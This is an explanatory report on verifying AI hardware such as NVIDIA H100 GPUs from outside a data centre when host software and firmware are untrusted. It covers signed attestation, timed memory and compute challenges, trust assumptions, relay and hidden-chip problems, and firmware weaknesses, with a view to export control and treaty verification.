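# Verifying AI hardware when the host software and GPU firmware cannot be trusted

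## What is being verified, and who controls each layer of an AI server

Verifying AI hardware means establishing, from outside a data centre, which AI chips the centre holds and what they are doing. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel and do most of the computation when a company trains or runs a large AI model. The verifier is the party that wants the evidence, and may be a customer, a chipmaker, a regulator or a foreign government. The prover operates the machines and may want to mislead the verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) uses the same two terms for states that check each other's compliance with an agreement.

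A remote verifier has no direct connection to the GPU. Its queries and the responses to them pass through a server that the prover controls. To judge a check, one therefore has to know which parts of that server could have changed the response.

### Where the question arises

Cloud customers face the problem of untrusted host software whenever they rent a GPU. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presents a system for computing on rented GPUs without trusting the provider. It assumes that the provider controls the device drivers, the operating system and the virtualisation software. Renting a dedicated machine does not change this much, since even dedicated cloud machines run the provider's virtualisation software.

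Export control raises the question on a larger scale. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, announced that some cloud providers outside the US would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks which chips they have and where (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

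Regulators are now concerned with who uses chips remotely as well as where the chips are. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Confirming that a chip is in the correct rack therefore does not show that the rule has been followed. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out the terms.

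Agreements between states would require even more verification. A treaty might limit how large a model anyone trains, or require certain tests before release, so the verifier would have to learn something about the computation itself. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They say the difficult part is making credible claims about which rules a computation has followed.

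### Five claims that are easy to run together

"Verify the chips" can mean any of the following.

1. Model: this is a genuine chip of the stated type, say an NVIDIA H100, and not a weaker chip or an imitation in software.
2. Identity: this is one particular H100, the one that left the factory under a known serial number.
3. Location: the chip is in this building, or at least in this country.
4. Code: the chip runs this firmware, or this AI model, or this training program.
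5. Exclusivity: the chip runs nothing else.

Proving a GPU's identity also establishes its model, provided the manufacturer's records are right. Otherwise, proving one claim does little to prove another. Evidence of location is of little use without proof of identity, because it may show only that some machine in the right city responded. A GPU can run an undeclared program alongside the declared one, so verifying the code claim does not verify the exclusivity claim.

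Exclusivity is harder to prove than the others because it is a negative claim. A single observation can refute it but can't establish it. A trustworthy log of everything the GPU had done would help, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that the H100 has no such log.

An official looking for smuggled chips needs to verify only model, identity and location. A cloud customer cares mainly about model and code. Enforcing a treaty that caps training runs requires verifying code and exclusivity at every relevant data centre. None of these five properties identifies who is renting the hardware. The new US rule depends on that information, so hardware evidence can only be part of enforcing it.

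### One job on its way through the server

Suppose a user wants an H100 GPU to multiply two large matrices and return the product. The job is first handled by the host, which is the server around the GPU, including its processor, operating system, driver and management controller.

The user's program calls functions in a library, which on NVIDIA hardware is usually CUDA. The library turns the request into a few kinds of command, mainly "copy this data" and "launch this kernel", a kernel being a program that runs on the GPU. Anyone who administers the operating system can replace the library. Telekine does this for a benign purpose, with a library that forwards the calls over the network to a GPU in another machine, so the user's own computer needs no GPU. Hunt and colleagues ran image-recognition models this way from Austin, using a data centre in Dallas. Correct results from CUDA calls therefore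 show only that a GPU, or something that behaves like one, exists somewhere.

The next layer is the driver, the part of the operating system that manages the GPU. It opens ranges of memory addresses that lead to the device, so the library can then write commands straight into the GPU's queue without going through the driver each time. More importantly for a verifier, almost everything a user can read about the GPU comes through the driver, including the model name, the serial number, the clock speed and the counters that record how busy the chip has been. The prover's administrator can install a modified driver that returns false readings. Monfared and colleagues state that a host with full privileges can also reset, forge or suppress the counters on the GPU itself, though they offer this as background and do not test it. A false clock speed is a particular problem for a verifier who times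 a computation, because the verifier needs the true speed to work out how long the computation should take.

If the user works in a virtual machine, it runs on a hypervisor, the software that decides what hardware each virtual machine appears to have. In a cloud, the provider controls the hypervisor. NVIDIA's documentation for its virtual GPUs includes a status listing from inside one such machine. The product name is "NVIDIA H100-80C", the serial number is "N/A", and the version number of the GPU's start-up firmware is all zeros. Software on the host shaped what the virtual machine could see. This example is legitimate, and another line in the listing gives the virtualisation mode, but a prover who controls the host software could change or remove that line.

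The management controller is a small separate computer on the server board that lets administrators reach the machine even when the main operating system is down. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), a study of NVIDIA's security design, assumes an adversary who can use this controller to change the GPU's configuration. The adversary can also load other firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU between virtual machines, or remove it from the server.

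The matrices travel from the host to the GPU over PCIe, the bus that connects the two. Normally, the host's administrators can read and change what crosses the bus, and can use it to reach the GPU's control registers and memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which isolates a workload from the machine's operator and provides evidence of that isolation, blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million register positions on an H100, once with the mode off and once with it on. With it off, 7.94% of positions returned a value and about 80% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned a value. NVIDIA does not publish the register specifications, so nobody outside the company can say what all of those positions are for. The experiment measured only what a host can read, so it does not show whether an attacker could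 use those positions.

Inside the GPU, a job first passes through a set of small control processors that run their own firmware. The GPU System Processor handles initialisation and divides up the chip's resources. Copy engines move data in and out, and encrypt it in confidential mode. A security processor, SEC2, checks and decrypts incoming data. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have another security processor, the Foundation Security Processor, which starts before the rest. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how it runs from read-only memory at power-on, independently of the host, and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run. This makes it the GPU's internal root of trust, the component that starts the chain of checks and that nothing else on the GPU checks.

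Control over this layer is split between the prover and NVIDIA. The firmware for the GPU System Processor is an ordinary file on the host's disk that ships with the driver, according to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* in NVIDIA's driver manual. The prover can delete or swap the file but should not be able to start a version that NVIDIA has not signed. Settings can be changed without new firmware, because the same security processor accepts requests to read or change options such as virtual-GPU mode and confidential mode.

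If the signature check can be bypassed, that would undermine every reading the driver takes, because they all depend on the firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers the Ampere generation and earlier, the most privileged firmware on these control processors "has access to pretty much everything on the chip". Outsiders also know little about how the chip's parts divide their work. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct this by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip, and they found that NVIDIA's talk and patents differ on which processor signs the evidence about the GPU's state.

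Finally, the matrices reach the compute units and the high-bandwidth memory beside them, and the GPU does the multiplication. This hardware is the only layer that the prover cannot rewrite. The threat models of Hunt and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues both exclude attacks that open the chip package. Gu and colleagues exclude them because they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Software can slow the chip down or keep it busy with something else, but it cannot add multipliers or widen the path to memory. The product then goes back across the bus and up through the same layers.

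### One GPU that looks like several, or several users on one

Operators often divide a GPU among users for commercial reasons. In passthrough, the hypervisor gives the whole physical GPU to one virtual machine, as Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata* explains. In time-slicing, several virtual machines take turns on the same compute units, each with a fixed share of the memory. Partitioning splits the hardware into instances with their own compute and memory, which NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* describes. NVIDIA gives seven as the maximum number of instances on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV) is a PCIe feature that lets one physical device appear on the bus as several, and NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software requires it to be enabled on recent chips. NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning* covers a set-up in which the hypervisor's administrator creates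 the partitions on the host, with full privileges there. The guest's driver installs the same way on a shared GPU, a passed-through GPU or a machine with no hypervisor. Sharing makes the exclusivity claim harder to verify, because the isolation that protects tenants from one another also prevents a verifier inside one slice from seeing what the other slices do.

### Two ways to ask

Most remote checks use either attestation or challenges. Attestation is evidence about a device's identity and loaded code, usually signed with a key that the device holds. A challenge is a fresh, unpredictable task whose correct answer must arrive before a deadline.

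A customer with an H100 in confidential mode can use attestation to check whether the GPU is in the expected state. NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anything in the measured file changes. The customer's software requests a report, which is a list of such hashes signed by the GPU. The software traces the signature back to NVIDIA through a chain of certificates, then compares the hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware version. If any hash differs, the check fails, meaning the GPU is not in the expected state.

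This is relevant to the model and identity claims, and to the code claim as far as it concerns firmware and configuration. The report contains nothing about the matrix multiplication from the example above or about the building. It can be trusted only if the secret has stayed in the chip and the measuring firmware has worked correctly.

One example of a challenge is Monfared and colleagues' residency test, which is meant to show that given data sits in the GPU's own memory. The verifier has the prover load 60 GB of incompressible random data into an H100, then sends fresh random numbers at an unpredictable moment. The GPU must mix these numbers with the stored data in a long hash computation that reads from scattered memory locations, and send back a short digest. The verifier checks the digest and the response time. If the data has been moved to the host's memory, the GPU has to fetch it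 over PCIe, which is far slower. In 550 measurements, the gap between the two cases exceeded 350 milliseconds. Because the data leaves little room on the GPU for a second large model, the test also gives some evidence of exclusivity, which the signed report hardly addresses.

That argument relies only on the speed of the hardware, not on a key or honest firmware. However, the researchers placed the data in one memory or the other themselves, and nobody was trying to cheat when they took the measurements. They set no formal threshold for passing, report no error rates, and call their measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs.

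## Trust assumptions, and the most a remote answer can show

The residency test does not depend on honest firmware, but a signed report shows little if the firmware is dishonest. A claim's trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave honestly for the claim to hold. What a verifier can conclude depends on which components it is willing to include in that base, and Monfared and colleagues distinguish four cases.

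### The four trust cases

In the worst case, the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU's firmware. The prover may have modified this software, or added a virtualisation layer that presents or imitates the GPU. The host, the firmware and perhaps other machines may also coordinate their answers to pass a check. Ordinary attestation fails here because the prover may control the code that writes the report. Monfared and colleagues argue that timing may still be informative, because a GPU that is busy with something else responds more slowly.

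A verifier is slightly better off if the host's processor has an enclave (a protected area that the operating system cannot read or change), such as Intel's SGX. The verifier can run a small program in the enclave to generate challenges and log the responses. The GPU is still untrusted, though, so the responses may be false even if the log records them accurately.

Confidential computing runs the workload in a protected virtual machine on the host and gives the GPU's readings basic protection. According to Monfared and colleagues, it does not guarantee control over the firmware or a proper account of how the GPU is used.

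Finally, the verifier may trust the host but not the GPU. For example, a government might run imported accelerators in its own tamper-resistant servers. The host can send the GPU challenges over a direct link and time the responses with a trusted clock. A slow response shows that something delayed the GPU, but not what caused the delay.

| What the verifier trusts | Signed report from the GPU | Driver readings and GPU counters | Log of challenges and answers | Timed answers |
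|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither host nor GPU | Unreliable | Unreliable | Only the verifier's own log, off site | Some value, with network delay included |
| An enclave on the host | Unreliable | Unreliable | Reliable if the enclave holds | Some value |
| Confidential computing on both | Reliable for firmware and settings, if the protection holds | Protected on the way out, but incomplete | Reliable if the protection holds | Some value, mainly for measuring use |
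| The host, but not the GPU | Unreliable | Reliable only for what the host measures itself | Reliable | Most value, with a short link and an honest clock |

Monfared and colleagues argue for these distinctions but did not test any of the four cases against a dishonest host.

Their list also omits a common situation, an honest GPU in a dishonest server. The operator controls everything on the host, which has no enclave, but cannot start GPU firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. Such a host can withhold or delay a signed report but can't forge one, as long as the signing key stays in the GPU and the verifier checks the signature on its own computer.

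### What the four cases leave open

All four cases concern software, but a prover may also have physical access to the machines. A cloud customer may worry mostly about a dishonest administrator tampering with software, but a regulator or treaty inspector faces a prover who owns the site and can tamper with the hardware. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken the enclaves of Intel and AMD processors, and have broken NVIDIA's confidential mode at low cost. NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the mode's scope. If the prover can defeat these protections, the enclave and confidential-computing cases both reduce to the case where the verifier trusts nothing.

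The prover may also have chips that the verifier doesn't know about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between verifying that a known data centre has accounted for all its computing and verifying that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Technical proposals often address only the first task. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for instance, is about detecting undeclared work on a declared cluster. But the two tasks are hard to separate, because a hidden chip might respond to challenges on behalf of a declared one. Given the estimated scale of chip smuggling, a verifier can't assume that there are no hidden chips.

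Trusting a signed report also means trusting the chip's designer. A US regulator may accept NVIDIA's signature, but a Chinese inspector might suspect that NVIDIA, or the US government through NVIDIA, could sign a false report. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification features built into chips, and say that states may need to replace insecure chips. Timed challenges depend less on the designer, because the verifier can buy sample chips and measure their speed. But a designer who worked with the prover could in principle supply a faster version than the one on sale.

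### Many arrangements can produce the same answer

If the verifier trusts nothing at the prover's end, it knows only three things about each challenge: what it sent, what answer it received, and when the answer arrived.

The declared H100 working alone could have returned the correct answer by the deadline, but so might a different H100 in the next room, a newer GPU that pauses before it responds, or several weaker GPUs that share the work. The verifier can rule out any arrangement that could not have met the deadline, but it cannot tell the rest apart because they all produce the same three pieces of information.

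Repeating the challenge helps against lucky guesses and network noise. But a setup that can answer correctly in time once can normally do so again, so a hundred correct answers tell the verifier little more than one does about which setup produced them.

Cryptographers have proved a version of this for location. In distance bounding, a verifier sends a random number and times its return. Because no signal travels faster than light, whoever responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier proof by Chandran and three co-authors that combining verifiers in different places cannot establish a prover's position if provers collude. The verifiers cannot distinguish an honest prover at the claimed position from a group of dishonest ones, none of whom is there. Each verifier learns that some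 responder is close enough, but not that it is the same responder. This remains true even if certain mathematical problems are assumed to be too hard for the provers to solve.

Buhrman and colleagues then asked whether quantum messages would get around the proof, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. They found that colluders can defeat any position check if they share enough entanglement, a quantum link between particles that they can prepare in advance. If the colluders share none at the start of each round, they pass a round of the researchers' own protocol with a probability of at most about 0.89, so their chance of passing a hundred rounds is at most roughly one in 115,000. The protocol is therefore secure only if the colluders' entanglement is limited, which the verifiers have to assume.

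Even a scheme that works may prove less than a verifier wants. The scheme in *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) formally guarantees only that at least one member of a colluding group was at the stated location, so the group may have done its real computing somewhere else.

### A minimum but never a maximum

A correct answer to a challenge can set a minimum on the computing power that the prover commands, but not a maximum. An arrangement of machines that passes would still pass with any number of GPUs added, because the extra GPUs could sit idle.

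The minimum a timed answer sets on the prover's computing speed can be quite precise. Suppose the verifier asks for the product of two fresh random matrices, each with 32,768 rows and columns, a size Monfared and colleagues used in their puzzles. The standard method takes about 2 × 32,768³ operations, or 70 trillion. If the correct product comes back within a tenth of a second, the prover must have carried out at least 700 trillion operations per second, assuming it used the standard method. It may have used one GPU or several, and may have had ten times as much computing power in reserve.

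Some challenges are puzzles that the GPU solves by trial and error, so the time per solution varies at random. Monfared and colleagues give a formula for this case. If the prover returns K solutions in t seconds, the lower confidence bound on its solving rate is

χ²(2K, α) / 2t

where α is the accepted risk of error and χ²(2K, α) is the point below which a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom has probability α. With 20 solutions in 100 seconds, the average rate is 0.20 per second and the 95% lower bound is about 0.13. One can calculate an upper bound in a similar way, here about 0.29. But that is a bound on the rate at which the prover submitted solutions, and the prover may have been able to go much faster.

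The same limit appears in peer-to-peer networks, where one computer may pose as many. Douceur shows in *The Sybil Attack* that even if a network makes each participant prove its resources before accepting it, a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable machine can pass as ρ machines. A verifier who counts GPUs through challenges is therefore measuring total resources in units of the weakest GPU that would pass. The verifier can put an upper bound on the number of false identities only if it already knows an upper bound on the participant's resources.

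Douceur also proves that the tests must be simultaneous. Otherwise, a single machine can take them one after another under any number of names.

A minimum GPU count can sometimes expose a false declaration. If the prover declares 1,000 GPUs but finishes work in a time that would require at least 1,200, either the declaration or the verifier's estimate of the work is wrong. A prover can avoid detection by responding more slowly.

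### Late, missing and wrong answers

Any arrangement of machines can respond late, including a fully compliant one, so a late answer does not show that the GPU was absent or busy with forbidden work. The host can hold back a response that the GPU produced on time, and a crash or network fault can also cause a delay. Wrong answers are no more conclusive, since the host can alter a correct one, and an intruder who controlled the host might do so to make an honest operator look guilty.

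An agreement can attach consequences to a missing answer even though it proves nothing about the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. It could also presume that the refusal indicates a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

The rule would need to allow for ordinary faults. If each of 1,000 honest GPUs independently misses one deadline in 1,000, about 63% of rounds will contain at least one miss. If the verifier therefore tolerates a 1% miss rate, the prover can omit ten GPUs from every round without penalty. Prompt retests would narrow this loophole but interrupt honest operators more often.

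### The assumptions behind any stronger conclusion

A verifier usually wants to conclude much more than that the prover has access to at least a certain amount of computing power. It needs five assumptions to conclude, for example, that a particular GPU did the work or that the GPU was doing nothing else.

1. No faster method exists. A prover with a better algorithm needs less hardware. For matrices, better algorithms do exist: a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 replaces eight half-size multiplications with seven. Using it once would cut the minimum of 700 trillion operations per second by up to an eighth. For timed checks of software, *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) makes the broader criticism that earlier schemes such as Pioneer and SWATT set no formal limit on how much hidden work a dishonest machine could fit in.

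2. The verifier knows the hardware and its clock speed. If it sets the deadline for a slower chip, a faster one has time to spare. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, a timed check of the code on a GPU, assume that the verifier knows the model, the number of cores, the memory architecture and the clock speed. A remote verifier can't rely on the driver for these.

3. The prover has declared all the capacity within reach, and the challenge occupies all of it. Without this, spare machines can do undeclared work while the declared ones respond.

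4. No helper answers. A helper is another machine that receives the challenge by relay, which means that the prover passes the challenge on and returns the helper's answer as its own. Monfared and colleagues propose to exclude helpers of a different model by examining small rounding differences in their arithmetic. Two GPUs of the same model produce the same differences, so the researchers accept helpers of the same model in their threat model.

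5. The verifier's own clock and channel are honest. If equipment under the prover's control records the arrival times, the prover can backdate a late answer. Work on location proofs states this assumption openly. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) assumes that the verifiers have accurate, synchronised clocks and a private channel between them.

Establishing a minimum for total computing power requires only the assumptions about the method and the verifier's clock, and a challenge the prover could not have predicted. The verifier must also know the hardware to convert that minimum into a number of GPUs, and must rule out helpers to attribute the work to a particular GPU. The exclusivity claim further depends on the assumption about declared capacity, which is the hardest to justify remotely.

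If the prover has declared all its hardware and the verifier challenges all of it at once, helpers are much less of a concern, because every possible helper is busy with its own challenge. Ruling out helpers does not show that the declaration is complete, though, because a hidden data centre can train a model without helping to answer any challenge.

Researchers made similar assumptions about small devices long before anyone proposed them for AI chips. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, lists three for timed software checks: the device does not collude with others, nobody can speed up the checking code, and nobody can split it across processors. *ASSURED* (2018), on software updates for embedded devices, says the timing assumptions hold only over a direct link and with an idealised checksum, and concludes that such checks are unsuitable over the internet.

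That verdict does not apply directly to every GPU challenge. Network noise of a few milliseconds would hide a tiny slowdown, but not the gap of more than 350 milliseconds in Monfared and colleagues' residency test. However, light could travel to the far side of the Earth and back in about 133 milliseconds, so a deadline that used most of the gap might give a helper on another continent time to answer, if the helper already held the data. Allowing for internet delays therefore also enlarges the region in which the verifier must assume there are no undeclared chips.

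*notes on software based compute usage verification*, a LessWrong post, is about whether GPU owners could use cryptography to prove that they do little besides one permitted computation. The author is not convinced that the problem needs solving, and suggests that the US and China could more simply put the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each one together. Physical control would then ensure some of what a remote verifier has to assume.

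### A worked example with 1,000 declared GPUs

Suppose a prover declares 1,000 identical GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The verifier sends each GPU a different 72 GB of random data, filling 90% of its memory. Later, the verifier challenges all 1,000 at once, and 1,000 correct answers arrive on time. Assume that nobody can compress the data, no faster way to answer exists, and the verifier's clock is right.

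The challenge data totals 72,000 GB, so the verifier can conclude that the prover has access to at least that much suitable memory. Because 900 of the GPUs could hold all of the data if completely filled, the memory evidence alone establishes only 900 of the 1,000 GPUs. Whether 900 could do the work of 1,000 depends on the deadline, because each would have to do about 11% more work in the same time. If the deadline leaves more slack than that, the other 100 may be free for something else, or may not exist.

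Even if every declared GPU responds for itself, each has 8 GB left over, for a total of 8,000 GB, or the memory of 100 GPUs. This scattered memory would be awkward to use together, but it is not negligible.

Now suppose the prover has an unknown number, u, of undeclared GPUs of the same model. The whole fleet then has as much free memory as 100 + u GPUs.

| Undeclared GPUs (u) | Share of all GPU memory that the challenge occupies | Free memory, in whole GPUs |
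|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% | 100 |
| 100 | 82% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 1,100 |
| 5,000 | 15% | 5,100 |

The verifier may receive the same answers in all four situations. If the prover had 1,000 undeclared GPUs close enough to meet the deadline, it could have them respond in place of the declared ones. The verifier would then receive 1,000 correct answers while all the declared GPUs were free for other work.

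A more demanding challenge helps only a little. If the verifier fills 99% of each GPU instead of 90%, the free memory falls from 100 + u to 10 + u. The challenge can reduce only the free memory on the declared machines, not u.

Testing the GPUs in batches would make the result much weaker. If the verifier loaded and tested 100 GPUs at a time, then moved on, the full memory of 90 GPUs could in principle be reused for all ten batches. Douceur's remedy for storage challenges is to leave the data in place and keep asking for new excerpts, so that a prover who had discarded the earlier data would eventually fail. He acknowledges that this takes up most of the machine's storage and so prevents it from doing much else. In this example, an honest operator would have 8 GB per GPU left for its own work. He suggests using valuable data for the challenge, compressed and encrypted differently for each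 machine.

An upper limit on u has to come from other evidence. Suppose a verifier concluded from sales records and inspections that the prover had at most 50 undeclared GPUs. If that limit were right, the free memory would be at most 150 GPUs' worth out of 1,050, or about 14% of the fleet's total. If it were 1,000 GPUs too low, the free memory could be 1,150 GPUs' worth out of 2,050, or 56%, and the verifier could not detect the mistake from the answers to the challenge.

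## Signed GPU attestation when the host or firmware is untrusted

Because each NVIDIA GPU signs with its own key, signed attestation can tell a declared GPU from an undeclared one of the same model, which a timed challenge cannot do. If 1,000 valid reports arrive under 1,000 different device certificates, and no key has left its chip, the prover can reach at least 1,000 genuine GPUs. This addresses the counting problem that Douceur described, since NVIDIA gives each chip only one identity. The prover may still have more GPUs, because an undeclared GPU need not send a report.

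Gu and colleagues also traced how an H100 produces a report and how NVIDIA's software checks it. They describe the normal procedure on a single GPU, with nobody trying to forge a report.

### From power-on to a signed report

Before an H100 can sign anything, it has to load its firmware, and each piece of code has to check the next.

1. The Foundation Security Processor starts from its read-only code, the boot ROM, which checks the signature on the processor's own firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip outside the GPU checks this firmware too.
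2. The driver on the host fetches the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which consists of a small loader and a larger management program. The driver puts both in ordinary host memory, then sends the Foundation Security Processor the loader's address, hash and signature.
3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the loader into the GPU, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets the loader run.
4. The loader copies the management program into the GPU's memory, checks that it is authentic and starts it.

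The GPU makes its own copy of the files before the firmware runs. This matters because the prover controls the host's memory and could change the original files at any time.

Once the loader passes its check, the GPU derives its attestation key from the built-in secret and the firmware measurements. The key has a private half for signing reports and a public half for checking them. The device identity key, which is fixed in each chip, signs a certificate for the public half.

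The evidence for some of this sequence is thin. Gu and colleagues took the start-up order from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, and they could not observe the last steps, which happen inside the chip. The order may also vary between generations, since the driver's code suggests that from Blackwell onwards the SEC2 security processor can start the GPU System Processor instead.

### Checking the certificates, then the hashes

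The verifier's software begins with a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key, and the device identity certificate identifies the individual GPU. The software gets the other three, the provisioner, model and root certificates, from the driver. These link the GPU's certificates to NVIDIA.

Since the prover may control the driver, the software discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. A false certificate further down then fails verification, because no chain of signatures connects it to the real root. The software also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

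Next, the software requests the report and checks its signature against the attestation certificate. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The software downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those versions, which list the permitted hashes. These files have their own certificate chain, and the software again supplies the root. If every hash matches, the user can set the GPU to accept confidential work.

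The software picks the reference file for the version named in the report, so old firmware with a known flaw passes the check unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the file for that version. A verifier therefore needs its own list of accepted versions, as well as a test that the firmware is genuine.

### Why a modified host should not be able to forge a report

The host has copies of the certificates, the reference values and the genuine firmware, none of which are secret, but it doesn't have the private attestation key. If it changes a single hash in a real report, the signature no longer matches.

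A host could also save a good report and present it again after something has changed. To prevent this, the verifier puts a fresh random number in each request and accepts only a signed report that contains it. The host can still refuse to pass on the request, which Gu and colleagues leave out of their threat model.

The signature check should stop the GPU from running altered firmware. If altered firmware ran anyway, its hash would differ from the reference value. The attestation key also depends on the firmware measurements, so altering a measured component would produce a different key, and the altered firmware could not sign with the original one. An official update can also change the key, so a new key does not prove tampering.

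| What the prover changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A hash in a finished report | The signature check fails |
| The root certificate from the driver | Nothing, because the verifier uses its own copy |
| Firmware, to a version NVIDIA has not signed | The GPU refuses to start it |
| Firmware, to an older signed version | The report contains the older version number |
| The driver's program code on the host | The GPU's report may look the same |

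The last row matters because the GPU measures only its own firmware and settings, so evidence about the driver and the rest of the virtual machine has to come from the host processor's attestation.

It also matters where the checking software runs. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, it runs in the protected virtual machine, on the prover's premises. That suits a customer who controls the virtual machine. An outside verifier needs the attestation report itself, because a prover with a modified virtual machine could falsely claim that the check had passed. One way to move the check elsewhere is to use Intel's Trust Authority, a separate attestation service. A client program on the server collects the evidence from the GPU driver and sends it to Intel, which verifies it.

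The design lets a remote verifier trust a GPU's report without trusting the host at all. The verifier still relies on the boot ROM and the processors that measure and sign to work as intended.

### Firmware that nobody authenticates

The argument fails at its first step if the GPU runs any firmware the host gives it. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), which proposes a defence, reports this weakness in Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. A small controller inside the Mali GPU schedules work and can access protected memory. The operating system loads the controller's firmware from an ordinary file, and the controller does not check who wrote it. Anyone who controls the operating system's kernel can therefore load firmware that reads the protected memory and alters the GPU's results.

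A signed report would not help such a GPU if the replaceable firmware did the measuring, since modified firmware could report the hash of the original. A component that the host cannot change must check or measure the firmware first.

Hasan gives the job of checking and loading the firmware to the secure monitor, a small program that runs in the most privileged mode of an Arm processor, beneath the operating system. The manufacturer packages the firmware with a manifest containing its version number and hash, and signs the package. The operating system may fetch the package but must hand it to the monitor, which checks the signature and version, loads the firmware and locks the memory that holds it.

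Checking and locking happen in a single step, so the operating system cannot swap the firmware between them. The version rule blocks a return to old firmware that is genuine but flawed. As written, it accepts only a version higher than the last one accepted. That would also reject the current firmware at the next restart, so a real product would need a slightly looser rule.

The defence moves trust from the operating system to the secure monitor. Hasan assumes that the monitor has no flaws, that the hardware can lock the firmware's memory and that the attacker has no physical access. These assumptions are plausible for a phone whose owner wants protection from malicious software, but much less so when the owner is the prover.

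The evidence for the defence is also preliminary. Hasan tested it in a software emulation on Google Colab, an online programming service, without a physical Mali GPU. The emulated monitor rejected altered firmware and blocked attempts to overwrite firmware it had approved. Verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average in the emulation, but this is a poor guide to its speed on a real device.

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs check signatures before running firmware, so the Mali weakness does not carry over to them directly.

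### Code compromised after the GPU measured it

A measurement is a hash of a component, taken when the GPU loads it. If someone exploits a flaw in genuine firmware to take control of it while it runs, the stored hash stays the same. The verifier can then request a new report with a new random number and still receive the expected hash. The random number proves that the signature is recent, but the signed measurement may be weeks old.

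If the attacker cannot also use the signing key, the report still identifies the GPU, and only its claim about the code is unreliable. If the attacker can make the GPU sign anything, the list of hashes is worthless too.

For NVIDIA's GPUs, it is hard to say which of these would happen because it is unclear whether the Foundation Security Processor or SEC2 does the signing. Gu and colleagues consider this unimportant for security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable as long as neither is compromised, but a verifier needs to know which one signs to work out what protection would remain if one were.

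Restarting the GPU forces it to load and measure its firmware again, and removes changes that existed only in working memory. But the host carries out the restart, and the firmware may change again before the next check.

A good attestation report does not guarantee that everything afterwards will run correctly, even if the firmware stays intact. Gu and colleagues examined the encrypted traffic between the driver and an H100 in confidential mode, including 1,588 types of control command. They concluded that an adversary who controls the host could observe some of this activity and partly undermine the integrity of the command sequence, even though the contents of the commands were encrypted. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting more of the exchange. A verifier who relies on attestation for the code claim therefore also relies on the protection of the running system.

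### A genuine report from a different machine

Suppose a verifier sends a request to a server in Singapore and gets back a valid report with the right random number. An NVIDIA GPU must have signed the report, but the signature doesn't show that the GPU is in that server, or even in Singapore.

To relay an attestation request, the prover only needs to control the host that receives it and have a connection to the GPU that signs. The prover doesn't need to steal a key or alter firmware. The verifier can still rely on the claims about the GPU's model and identity, because a real GPU with that identity responded, but not on claims about its location or that it is doing the work of the server in question.

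Confidential mode can partly solve this problem for a customer. When the mode starts, the driver in the protected virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that encrypt their later traffic. If the GPU that signed the report also holds those keys, only that GPU can decrypt the customer data that the virtual machine sends. This ties the GPU to the virtual machine but doesn't show which building either is in, which a regulator looking for smuggled chips needs to know.

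The link also helps the regulator only if the virtual machine at the other end can be trusted. If a prover supplies both the virtual machine and the GPU, the regulator may learn nothing from a secure connection between them. The regulator would need the host processor to attest to the virtual machine, and some way to tie that processor to the site as well.

### Keys exposed through physical access

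Signed attestation assumes that no one can extract the signing keys from the hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server's memory bus could defeat the attestation of current Intel and AMD processors. Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protections.

That boundary leaves out the treaty inspector's case, in which the prover owns the site.

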